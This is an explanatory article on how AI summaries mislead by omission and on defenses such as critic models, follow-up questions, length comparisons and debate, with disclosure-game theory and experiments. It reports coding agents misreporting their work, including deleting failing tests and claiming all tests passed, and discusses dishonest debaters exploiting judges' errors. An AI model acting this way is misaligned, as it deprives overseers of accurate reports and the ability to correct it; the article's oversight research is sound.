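# Critics, follow-up questions, length comparisons and debate as defenses against selective AI summaries

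## How a true summary can mislead, and four ways to expose what it leaves out

AI systems now write many of the summaries people use to make decisions. A large language model may condense a hospital record for the next doctor, a company filing for an investor, or several hours of its own programming for the developer who assigned the job. The reader rarely has time to read the full material. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent's report often becomes the main account of what changed, and the developer uses it to decide what to accept and what to look into.

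A summary can mislead by including false or altered content, which is called a commission error. A selective summary contains only true statements, but its choice of facts leads the reader to a wrong conclusion. The material being summarized, such as a document, a transcript or an agent's log, is the source record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures in one experiment. Researchers asked agents to review a set of files and examined the runs in which an agent had skipped some. In 52.8% of these runs, the agent committed a commission error by claiming to have read everything. In another 27.5%, it never mentioned the skipped files.

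A reader can check a false sentence against the source, but an omitted fact leaves no text to verify, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out. Research has mostly focused on false sentences. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks of misleading model output and found that all of them test fabrication but only 18% test omission. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, searched the papers of a large 2025 computational linguistics conference and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission".

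### Why facts go missing

Summaries leave some things out for lack of space. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and a report referred to about one action in eleven. That is not evidence of bad faith, since a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

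Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured how often models leave out important facts when pressed to be brief. He asked five models 100 everyday questions and listed the critical items for each question, meaning information that changes the decision or protects the user. Saving one line about the user, "Prefers short, simple answers", cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 482 words to 38 and raised the share of its answers missing a critical item from 16% to 64%. Across all the models and several such notes about the user, the share rose by 14 points, but by only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of equal length, so most of the increase came from the answers being shorter. Some short answers still included the critical information. When asked where to put a petrol generator out of the rain, the same Gemini model gave a 23-word answer that included the instruction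 to keep it 20 feet from the house and any windows.

A summarizer with a tight length limit has to judge which facts matter most, and can judge poorly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had language models compress the management discussion in companies' quarterly filings to a fixed number of bullet points. The summaries kept the headline results, but caveats, comparisons and offsetting signals fell from 25% of the facts in the filings to 9% of those in the summaries. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 mini to preserve the details needed to interpret each point. The share of filings for which the summary changed the investment view of a model reading it fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. The number of bullets had not changed, so the improvement has to come from better selection.

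The remaining cause, intent to mislead, is much harder to establish. Shi and colleagues ask for functional evidence of three things: an objective the system pursues, a representation that misleading the recipient would advance that objective, and a choice of output made on that basis. The output alone can't supply this evidence, because the same words can come from a side effect of training or from a goal. In a trace from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a coding agent identified a defect, left it unfixed, and reported "All tests passing." In *AgentSWE* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash left four regressions (results that had become worse) out of its final report, though it had recorded them earlier. Both records show that the agent knew the fact it left out, but not that it left the fact out because the reader would object to it.

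The cause of an omission matters mostly because it determines which remedy will work. A higher length limit helps an author who ran out of room, and clearer instructions help one who misjudged what the reader needed. But an author who gains from the omission will use the extra room for other facts, and may well answer follow-up questions just as selectively.

### When a missing fact counts

Every summary omits nearly everything, so a useful definition has to pick out the omissions that do harm. Let $s$ be the summary and $f$ a fact in the source record that $s$ lacks. The reader chooses an action $a$ with utility $U(a)$, which depends on how things turn out. On the summary alone, the best choice is

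$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a \; E[U(a)\mid s],$$

and $a^*(s,f)$ is the best choice for a reader who has the fact as well. The fact $f$ is a decision-relevant omission if $a^*(s,f)\neq a^*(s)$. Its cost is

$$C=E[U(a^*(s,f))\mid s,f]-E[U(a^*(s))\mid s,f].$$

Both terms use the fuller information, so the cost compares two actions under the same, better-informed view. It can't be negative, because $a^*(s,f)$ is by definition the best action under that view.

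Here is an invented case. A coding agent prepares a new version of a company's software. Among the tests (small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should) 37 fail, and the agent deletes them. It then reports that all tests passed, which is true of the tests that remain. The manager must release the version or wait. A release that works gains 100,000, a release that fails loses 500,000, and waiting yields 0. Given the report, the manager puts the chance of failure at 5%, so release is worth

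$$0.95\times 100{,}000-0.05\times 500{,}000=+70{,}000,$$

and she releases. Had she known of the deletion she would have put the chance at 40%, which makes release worth

$$0.60\times 100{,}000-0.40\times 500{,}000=-140{,}000.$$

She would have waited. The omission costs $0-(-140{,}000)=140{,}000$. (The drop in what she can expect from the release is larger, 210,000, but 70,000 of that was never there to be had.)

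Releasing and waiting are worth the same when the chance of failure is one in six. Suppose the agent had deleted only a couple of tests, and knowing this would have raised her estimate to 10%. Release would still be the right choice, worth 40,000, so the omission would lose her nothing by this measure, although it would leave her overconfident. However, checking facts one at a time can miss omissions that matter only in combination. Two omitted facts might each raise the estimate to 12% but together raise it to 25%. Only the pair is decision-relevant, so $f$ sometimes has to stand for a group of facts.

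The definition also depends on who is reading. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which presents a rating instrument for clinical summaries, makes the same distinction by calling an omission "pertinent" if the missing information would prompt an action. If a consultant recommends that the family doctor arrange a bone density scan, leaving this out is pertinent because the family doctor has to act on it. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in hospital summaries, instead uses past summaries to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include a given sentence, and separately estimates whether the new summary covers it. This is far easier to compute than expected utility, but a fact that clinicians habitually leave out will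 look unimportant even where it would have changed the treatment.

Lee and colleagues come closest to measuring the formal definition. Two language models, acting as investors, read each source and each summary three times and judged the company's outlook bearish, neutral or bullish. One-shot summaries by GPT-5.4 mini changed the leading judgment for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the earnings calls. Some of that is noise, since rereading the original changed the judgment for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. The researchers then added omitted facts back to summaries that had flipped the judgment. Restoring caveats and comparisons recovered the original judgment in 37% of the flipped filings, against 16–19% for an equal number of boilerplate or random facts. This suggests that omitting particular facts partly caused the flips, though in most cases restoring them did not recover the original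 judgment. The study assigned no loss to a flip, so the figures measure only how often the models' judgments changed.

### Four defenses

A critic model reads a summary, usually with its source record, and reports flaws to the reader. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to do this for summaries of short texts. The critic received the passage, the question and the answer, and had to describe a flaw in ordinary language. In one example, the answer described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. For the release decision, the critic would get the agent's log and the report, and be asked to name anything in the log that bears on the release but is missing from the report. The manager would receive the report plus a note that the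 agent deleted 37 failing tests, ideally with the log line that records the deletion.

A queryable report lets the reader ask further questions without seeing the source record. The answers may come from the agent that wrote the report, another model with access to the record, or a search of the record. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have repaired a database's setup. It re-examined its routine only after the user met the same errors again and challenged the claim, and it then found that the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had made an unsupported claim, and the recurring errors gave the user a reason to question it. Readers tend to have no such clue when a report omits something. In Cahyono's tests with the saved preference for short answers, 78–96% of the answers that dropped a critical item gave no sign that anything was missing.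 An honest answer to "Did you delete or disable any tests?" would settle the manager's case, but she has to think of asking the question.

In a length comparison, one or more models summarize the same source record at different lengths, and a person or program looks for facts that appear in one version but not another. Only the summarizing models need access to the source record. The reader receives the differences, for example that a 500-word report mentions the removal of 37 tests and the 50-word report doesn't. This method suits omissions caused by lack of space or uncertainty about what matters. It can't reveal a fact missing from every version, so a model can conceal a fact by leaving it out of all of them.

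In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, the person or model that decides between them. In the version relevant here, both debaters have the source record, and the judge sees either none of it or only what they quote. One would argue for release and the other for waiting, and the second debater's best argument is the deleted tests. The judge doesn't need to know what to ask, because each debater benefits from raising what the other left out. A fact that helps neither answer could still go unmentioned. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. If the consultant is assigned "release", the judge learns of the deletion only by asking the right questions, so the comparison indicates how much the rival adds.

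### Two error rates and the reader's decision

A check's detection rate is the share of flawed summaries it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries it flags. Neither is useful alone, since a check that flags everything detects every flaw. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 news previews, each a headline with an image, along with the full article. In half of the previews, omissions created an impression that the article didn't support. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 42% of the misleading previews and 5% of the sound ones. Its "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering, flagged 71% and 32%. Their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 68% and 70%.

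Which check serves the manager better depends on what she does when it raises a flag. Suppose, for illustration, that checks with these error rates existed for software reports, and that of every 100 reports, 10 conceal a deletion like the one above and the other 90 are sound, with a 5% chance of failure. If she waits at every flag, each true alarm saves her 140,000 and each false one loses her 70,000. With Qwen3-VL-8B's rates, she gets 4.2 true alarms and 4.5 false ones, and ends up 273,000 better off than with no check. With the Thinking version's rates, she gets 7.1 true alarms and 28.8 false ones, and ends up 1,022,000 worse off. The Thinking version becomes the better choice if she opens the log at each flag and can quickly see whether the alarm is real, because a false alarm then takes minutes of her time instead of holding up a release. A flag that names the missing fact and where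 to find it is therefore much more useful than a bare warning.

Detecting an omission also doesn't help if the reader makes the same choice anyway. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface built to help people find errors in an agent's work raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A reader can also do without the missing fact. Cahyono had the model GPT-6 Luna play the user and state a plan after reading each answer. The notes the assistant had stored about the user greatly affected how many critical items were missing, but between 20% and 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed whatever the notes contained. Cahyono attributes this to a capable reader filling the gaps from its own knowledge. For that reader, most of the missing items were not decision-relevant omissions in the sense defined above. Whether human readers would do as well without them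 is untested.

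## What formal models predict about questions, rivals and critics

Economists have studied selective reporting for decades. Their standard model is the disclosure game, in which a sender has information the reader needs and wants the reader to form a favorable view. The sender may withhold facts but not falsify them, usually because the reader could later check a false statement and punish the sender. A selective summary fits this model, which predicts fairly precisely how much the sender can hide.

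### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a sender can hide nothing from a skeptical enough reader. Suppose again that a coding agent reports to a manager, and that it has run a stress test on the new version. The score is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely, and the agent tries to make the manager's estimate of the score as high as possible. It can report the true score or leave it out.

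If the agent always left the score out, the manager would estimate 50. An agent with a 75 or a 100 would then do better by reporting, so the manager should expect those scores to appear. A missing score now has to be 0, 25 or 50, which average 25, so an agent with a 50 reports too. That leaves 0 and 25, which average 12.5, so an agent with a 25 also reports. Only a 0 goes unreported, so the manager knows that a missing score is a 0. Economists call this unraveling.

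In general, let $S$ be the set of scores the agent would withhold. A manager who sees no score estimates it as $E[q\mid q\in S]$. If $S$ contains several scores, the highest is above this average, so an agent holding it gains by reporting it. $S$ can therefore contain only one score, which must be the lowest possible, because an agent with a lower score would also prefer silence. The same argument applies to reports that are true but vague. If the agent reports that the score was "at least 50", a skeptical manager assumes it was exactly 50.

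For this to work, the manager has to know that a stress test took place, that the agent has the score, and that it had reason to report a good one. She also has to treat a missing score as evidence. If she assumes a missing score is average, the agent can hide everything below 50. She can set up the right conditions for one fact at a time. If every report must have a line for deleted or disabled tests, a blank there is alarming, while the same omission in a free-form report doesn't stand out. But no form has a line for everything that could go wrong, and she can't be skeptical about a missing fact if it hasn't occurred to her that the fact might exist.

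Unraveling also requires that reporting have no cost. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) adds a cost of disclosure. In a summary, the obvious cost is the room a fact takes from other facts. Let the score be uniform on $[0,1]$ and let reporting it cost $c$. An agent at the threshold $t$ gets $t-c$ by reporting and $t/2$, the average of the withheld scores, by staying silent. Setting these equal gives $t=2c$. If $c=0.1$, the agent withholds the lowest fifth of scores even though the manager is fully skeptical.

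### When the sender may have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, changed a different assumption by supposing that, with some probability $p$, the sender has learned nothing and can't prove it. In the example, the agent may have no score to report because it never ran the stress test, so the manager can no longer treat a missing score as the worst one.

Let the score $q$ again be uniform on $[0,1]$, with reporting free. An agent that has a score reports it if it is above some threshold $t$. A report without a score then comes from one of two groups. Agents that never ran the test make up $p$ of all cases, and the programs they worked on would average $1/2$. Agents hiding a score below $t$ make up $(1-p)t$ of all cases, and their scores average $t/2$. The manager's estimate is the weighted average:

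$$E[q\mid \text{no score}]=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}p+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)t^2}{p+(1-p)t}.$$

An agent exactly at the threshold is indifferent between reporting and silence, so this estimate has to equal $t$. Multiplying out gives

$$(1-p)t^2+2pt-p=0,$$

and the positive root is

$$t=\frac{\sqrt p-p}{1-p}=\frac{\sqrt p}{1+\sqrt p}.$$

At $p=0.25$ the threshold is one third, so an agent with a score in the bottom third hides it. Substituting $t$ into the denominator gives $\sqrt p$ as the share of reports without a score. In a share $1-\sqrt p$ of those reports, the agent is hiding a score.

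| Chance the agent has no score ($p$) | Scores that stay hidden | Reports without a score | Of those, concealing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | below 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 25% | below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

Because of the square root, agents can conceal a lot even when few of them are honestly ignorant. If only one agent in a hundred skips the stress test, the others can hide the worst 9% of scores. For coding agents, $p$ is probably not small. Smyth and colleagues easily found runs in which an agent never opened some of the files it was supposed to review.

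In this model, the skeptical manager is right on average. At $p=0.25$ she estimates one third when she sees no score, which is the true average. But she underestimates the programs of agents that never ran the test, which average one half, and overestimates the programs of agents hiding a score, which average one sixth. A credulous manager who assumes one half whenever the score is missing does worse, because agents then hide every score below one half and the true average for programs without a score is only 0.35.

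### What a question changes

Suppose the manager can ask "Did you run the stress test?" and gets a truthful answer. A yes rules out the innocent explanation for a missing score, which is that the agent never ran the test. The manager is then in the game of Grossman and Milgrom, where $p$ is zero, and she can take a refusal to give the score as a sign that it is terrible. If the agent says no, she estimates one half, which is now the right estimate for agents who give that answer.

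An agent could falsely answer that it never ran the test. The manager would still be better placed than before, because the agent would have made a commission error that the log contradicts. A source record is especially useful here because a complete log shows which commands an agent ran and which it didn't, whereas a company director can't easily prove that she never received a piece of news.

An imperfect check lets any agent that gets past it hide more than it could have without the check. Say that a search of the log finds the stress test 80% of the time if the agent ran it, and never turns up a test that didn't happen. With $p=0.25$, the search shows that the agent has a score in 60% of all cases, and the score is then disclosed. In the other 40%, the search finds nothing, which gives the manager more reason to believe that there was no test. The chance that the agent has no score is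 now $0.25/0.40$, or 62.5%, and the threshold below which the agent hides its score rises from 0.33 to 0.44. The search still does far more good than harm, because concealment falls from 25% of all cases to under 7%, but a manager should be wary of treating an empty search as clearance.

A queryable report should therefore help most with questions about what the author looked at and did, if someone can check the answers against the record. There is no such theoretical support for asking "Is there anything else I should know?", because the agent can answer with another true but unhelpful fact.

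### Rivals who hold the same facts

The manager may not know what to be skeptical about. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between informants can make up for that. For a sophisticated reader who knows what each informant wants, skepticism may be enough without competition. Several informants can still mislead an unsophisticated reader, but if their interests are sufficiently opposed, she can act naively on whatever they tell her and still choose well.

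A wrong choice can't last as long as someone who can correct it gains from doing so. Suppose the manager would choose wrongly based on what she has heard so far. One informant wants release, the other wants her to wait, and both have the full record. One of them therefore prefers the choice she would make with all the facts, and can bring it about by producing the missing ones.

The result fails when nobody argues for the right choice. If two suppliers compete to sell monitoring software to the manager, each will tell her about the other's faults, but neither will mention that the tools she already owns would do the job. A debate between "buy A" and "buy B" has the same defect, which a third debater arguing for keeping her current tools would fix. So whoever chooses the options also decides which omissions the rivals will expose.

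Milgrom and Roberts assume that the informants already know the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies the case where someone has to look for them and the organization can tie pay only to the resulting decision. Suppose a manager will keep to the existing schedule unless she hears a good reason to speed up or a good reason to cancel, and will also keep to it if she hears both. A search for either kind of reason succeeds half the time. An investigator who gets a bonus when the decision departs from the schedule has a 50% chance of earning it after one search. Searching for both kinds of reason also gives a 50% chance of finding exactly one, so the second search doesn't improve the investigator's chance of a bonus. An investigator who finds both reasons would gain by hiding one.

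The two searches can instead be split between two advocates, each of whom gets a bonus if the decision goes their way. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. One who does search wins 25% of the time, when the rival's search fails. Both therefore have a reason to search, even though each would hide evidence that hurt their own case. The same argument applies to models trained on rewards. A single summarizer that is supposed to weigh both sides may have little incentive to look for a fact that makes its own conclusion less clear, while a critic whose only job is to find such facts has a strong incentive to look for them.

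Neither paper limits how much the reader will listen to, but *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) makes that limit central. Five facts each favor either release or waiting, and the right choice is the one most of them favor. Two debaters know all five facts, but each can cite only facts that favor their own side, and the manager has time to hear only two. If one debater cites both facts, the best decision rule still gives the wrong choice in 4 of the 32 possible combinations of facts. If the first debater cites one fact and the second answers with another, the best rule is wrong in 3.

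The gain is small, and it comes from what the manager can infer when the rival fails to give a valid answer. In one of the best rules, only fact 2 counts as an answer to fact 1, and only fact 4 as an answer to fact 3, while each of the other facts has two valid answers. If the first debater cites fact 1 in favor of release and the rival can't answer with fact 2, the manager learns that fact 2 also favors release, even though nobody cited it. This is unraveling again, and it requires her to know which reply would have been valid. A manager who only counted the facts on each side would hear one for release and one for waiting, which wouldn't help her decide.

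### Debate as a way to train AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through such a contest. The debaters take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. The winner gets the reward, so one system's gain is the other's loss. In their example about where to go on vacation, one debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Both statements may be true, and each reveals something the previous speaker left out.

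The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Irving and his co-authors supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick calculations and hears from a single untrusted expert can settle problems that have a short, checkable solution (the class NP). If the judge instead hears two experts who debate perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which includes problems that need only modest memory but may take an astronomical number of steps.

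An example from the comments on Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a related proposal, shows where the extra power comes from. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time needs the total of a long list. One debater must state the total and the sum of each half. If the total is false, either the two sums don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is also false. The rival points to a half with a false sum, and the first debater splits that half in two and states the sum of each part. If the list has 1,024 numbers, ten splits leave a single number, which the judge can look up. A lone expert would have to walk the judge through the whole list, because the judge would have no reason to trust a claim about the sum of either half.

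This method is well suited to catching omissions. The log of a long session may be far too long for the manager to read, but the rival can point to the line that records the deletion, and she has to read only that line. However, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) guarantees only that the debater proposing an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is correct. That doesn't help the manager if training never finds the strategy. The paper also argues that research on oversight should center on learning.

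*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a simpler model of debate that is close to the disclosure games. In these "feature debates", the debaters take turns revealing true features of the world to a judge who can see only a few of them. Debaters cannot lie, but they may still gain by confusing the judge or by stalling until the rounds run out. For example, if the rival needs three facts to show that the release is unsafe and the debate allows two, the manager will never hear the complete case, and she may learn nothing from the first two facts without the third.

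### Rewarding a critic for changing the reader's mind

Hubinger's proposal replaces the second debater with a forecast. One model, which he compares to a market maker, predicts what a human will believe about a question at the end of the process. Another, the adversary, produces a piece of information or an argument. The market maker updates its prediction, and the adversary's reward is the distance it moved:

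$$r_t=|p_{t+1}-p_t|,$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted final belief before the adversary's $t$-th contribution. The two models repeat this until the prediction stops moving. The aim is a market maker whose first prediction already takes into account everything an adversary could bring up.

Suppose the market maker has read the agent's favorable report and predicts that the manager will put the chance of failure at 5%. If the adversary reveals the 37 deleted tests, the prediction rises to 40% and the adversary earns 0.35. The adversary earns nothing for revealing a fact that the manager already has or that makes no difference to her. This looks like the right reward for a critic that looks for omissions, and nobody has to list the important facts beforehand.

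However, the formula has no term for truth or relevance. A commenter on the proposal objects that the adversary would look for the most persuasive argument in a given direction, which may not be the most relevant one. In the commenter's example, the human has to estimate the sum of 100 numbers. The adversary claims to have sampled two at random, a 20 and a 30, and concludes that the total is about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Both numbers are real, so if the adversary had only shown them and let the human assume they were typical, it would have produced a selective summary of its own.

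Hubinger replies that such an argument earns nothing if a later argument can undo it. That depends on whether the reward follows the reader's immediate belief or her predicted final belief. Suppose the adversary tells the manager that a similar release failed last month, and she raises her estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to 60%. She would return to 5% if she learned that last month's failure came from a component this version doesn't use. If the adversary is rewarded for her immediate reaction, the misleading comparison earns 0.55, more than deleting the tests does. If it is rewarded for movement in the predicted final belief, and the market maker predicts the reply, the comparison earns nothing. The deletion still earns 0.35, unless someone can show that the tests were obsolete and 5% was therefore about right.

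A right of reply thus tends to favor omitted facts over tricks, because facts are harder to rebut. It works only if a reply exists, there is room for it, and the reader finds it more convincing than the trick. The same commenter points out that the whole exchange has to fit within the length the human will read. Arguments can also be circular. The adversary might support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and then support that belief by citing 8 − 5 = 2. In a debate, the rival can point out the circle if it is short enough to show.

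An adversary that maximizes its total reward could also start with the misleading comparison and then correct it. If the market maker failed to anticipate this, its prediction would go from 5% to 60% and back, and the adversary would be rewarded for both moves. Hubinger therefore requires a "myopic" adversary, which maximizes only the reward for its current step, and he suggests a separate check to enforce this. His proposal left open how to train such a system reliably. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the market idea to groups of language models, which trade by presenting evidence to move a shared probability. The paper describes this trading as an incentive to contribute truthfully, but Hubinger's commenters give reasons to doubt that trading alone creates that incentive.

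Even a true and lasting change of belief is an imperfect measure of what the manager needs. The critic receives 0.35 for moving her from 5% to 40%, which saves her 140,000, and the same 0.35 for moving her from 40% to 75%, which saves her nothing because she would have waited anyway. Rewarding the critic according to the cost of the omission, as defined earlier, would fix this, but someone would have to state what each outcome is worth. Another limitation is that a successful market maker gives her a number without the fact behind it. In Hubinger's extension to open-ended questions, the market maker predicts the human's final answer in words, which could include the reason.

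### Arguments too long to refute

The 2018 analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest one could always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters have limited computing power and can't always find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes raised in 2020. A dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that an equally capable opponent can't efficiently refute. For example, a proof might have a hundred plausible steps and a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can only say that there is a flaw somewhere. The judge can't accept that as a refutation, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound proof.

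A rival can usually point out an omitted fact easily, but the defender's reply tends to be harder to answer. The agent's defender could concede that the agent deleted 37 tests and then argue, one test at a time, that each was obsolete. If one of these 37 justifications is false, the deletion may have hidden a real fault, but the rival still can't show that the omission matters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. For the hundred-step proof, the estimator can give every step 98%. If errors are independent, the probability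 that all hundred steps hold is only 13%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without locating the flaw. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't show that any particular estimate is badly off.

By the same arithmetic, the conclusion would be 90% likely if each step were 99.9% likely. The verdict depends on the difference between 98% and 99.9%, which no judge can reliably tell apart on a question of judgment. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion.

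Li, Xun and colleagues make stability a rule of the debate. Alice defends a claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and Bob may either dispute one of these or show that her case is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice says that a modeling assumption is sound because most published papers support it, and counts two-thirds of the papers on her side. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have miscounted at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob, picking one at random from her two-thirds, has a probability of at least $(1/6)/(2/3)=1/4$ of finding a miscounted paper. But if Alice claims just 50 papers out of 99, a single miscounted paper overturns the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rule lets him object instead that her case is too sensitive to small errors.

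The researchers measure this fragility with a number $\rho$, defined so that Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false claim. In the two-thirds case $\rho$ is 4. If each disputed claim is broken down again, to a depth of $d$, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim that the judge can check is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three levels of 99 papers each, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate of finding a false one. About 290 debates would catch Alice with 99% probability. The defense of the deleted tests scores badly, with a $\rho$ of 37, because it needs all 37 justifications to hold. Under any strict limit on $\rho$, the defender would lose or have to find a sturdier argument, for instance that other tests cover the same functions several times over.

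This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question rather than on average over many, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats the human judge as a black box that only returns answers can do substantially better on the same class of problems. But some true claims depend on a single weak point, and the rule works against those too. An honest critic whose only evidence is one ambiguous log line would have trouble winning.

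### How little the judge needs to read

A manager will want to know what all this costs her in time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no entries) the judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. Their main tool is cross-examination, an idea that goes back to research at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe. Alice writes out every step of a computation. Bob names one step that doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's result at that step and the two inputs, and ignores everything else. Naming one of $m$ steps takes $\log_2 m$ bits, so the judge reads

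$$\log_2 m+3$$

bits altogether. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors show that this logarithmic growth holds for essentially every problem that debate can settle efficiently. They put the cost at about 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That is close to the minimum for an input of this size. A computation with a million million steps on the same input would take 43 by their formula, which is still very little.

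In a log with a million lines, the rival can therefore direct the manager to the right line with a 20-bit address, so the log's length hardly adds to her work. But the result measures that work in bits, not minutes. It also assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who checks a single logical step without error, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would behave this way. Seeing that an entry deletes 37 tests is nearly as simple as checking a logical step, but deciding whether the deletion should delay a release is harder.

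### When the judge makes mistakes

A debate can narrow a dispute to one small claim, but the verdict then depends on how the judge rules on that claim. Occasional random mistakes do limited damage. If five judges each err 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and adding judges doesn't help.

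Debaters can also seek out the judge's mistakes. Suppose a dispute could end in any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge reliably misjudges ten of them. She is right about a random claim 99% of the time. But a dishonest debater who knows which claims she misjudges can win by steering the debate to any one of them, and training that rewards winning will tend to produce debaters who can do this. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. They call the problem judge hacking. On their account, safety depends on the judge's accuracy on the worst claims a debater can reach, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that. They suggest juries with diverse members, whose mistakes are less likely to coincide.

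Human judges have weaknesses of this sort. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that the few judges who mentioned a debater's bias sided with that debater about as often as the rest did. For selective summaries, the most worrying systematic error is neglect of missing evidence. If the manager tends to give little weight to omissions when told about them, the rival can lose even when it is right every time.

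### What the models have in common

All these results require that someone other than the summary's author can read the record, or at least that the reader knows what the record should contain. Someone with access may still miss a fact that the summary omits. If two independent readers of a log each miss a given line 25% of the time, both miss it in about 6% of cases. Two copies of the same model may well both miss it in nearly 25% of cases, because they share the same training. Rewarding disagreement will not get them to cite a line that neither has recognized as important.

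That second party must also gain from speaking up. Assigning two systems opposite answers guarantees this only for facts that bear on the choice between those answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which true claims to present, even when the verdict is correct. A critic rewarded for finding flaws has an incentive to report flaws of any kind, and to make some up unless someone checks its claims.

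Checking the facts has to take no more effort than the reader is willing to make. In the disclosure games the sender can't lie, and in debate the judge can look up the last disputed point. A log that software records automatically comes close to meeting this condition, but notes that the agent writes about its own work don't, because the agent could leave the deletion out of both the notes and the report. If it does, the manager can't check the answer to a question about the deletion, and a critic or rival who reads only the notes knows no more than the manager.

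Lastly, a rival or a critic saves the reader from having to suspect a gap and think of the right question, but she still has to verify what it claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic's help depended on whether the judge treated its statements as claims to check or as testimony to summarize. In theory, one log line can be enough, provided the reader opens the log.

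## Experiments in which a critic model helps a human reader

Saunders and colleagues ran the first major test of whether a critic model helps people find what is wrong with a summary. Contractors, called labelers in the paper, received a passage, a question about it and a summary of up to a paragraph answering the question. The passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The labelers had to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They worked alone in half the conditions, and in the rest they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by its own estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click.

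The summaries came from the model, from a labeler answering honestly, and from the same labeler trying to mislead. The misleading summaries most resemble selective reporting. Labelers tried to give them severe flaws that a reader would take a long time to notice. Some contradicted the passage, and others left out important details that were easy to overlook. For each misleading summary, the labeler also wrote down the criticism a careful reader should make, and later checked whether the other labelers had made it.

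### Finding flaws in summaries

Labelers found the intended flaw 27±5% of the time without help and 45±5% of the time with the model's critiques. The margins are one standard deviation, so the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its uncertainty. That is decent evidence of a real effect, but labelers with critiques still missed more than half of the intended flaws. The paper combines contradictions and missing details in one detection rate, so it doesn't show how much the critic helped with omissions alone.

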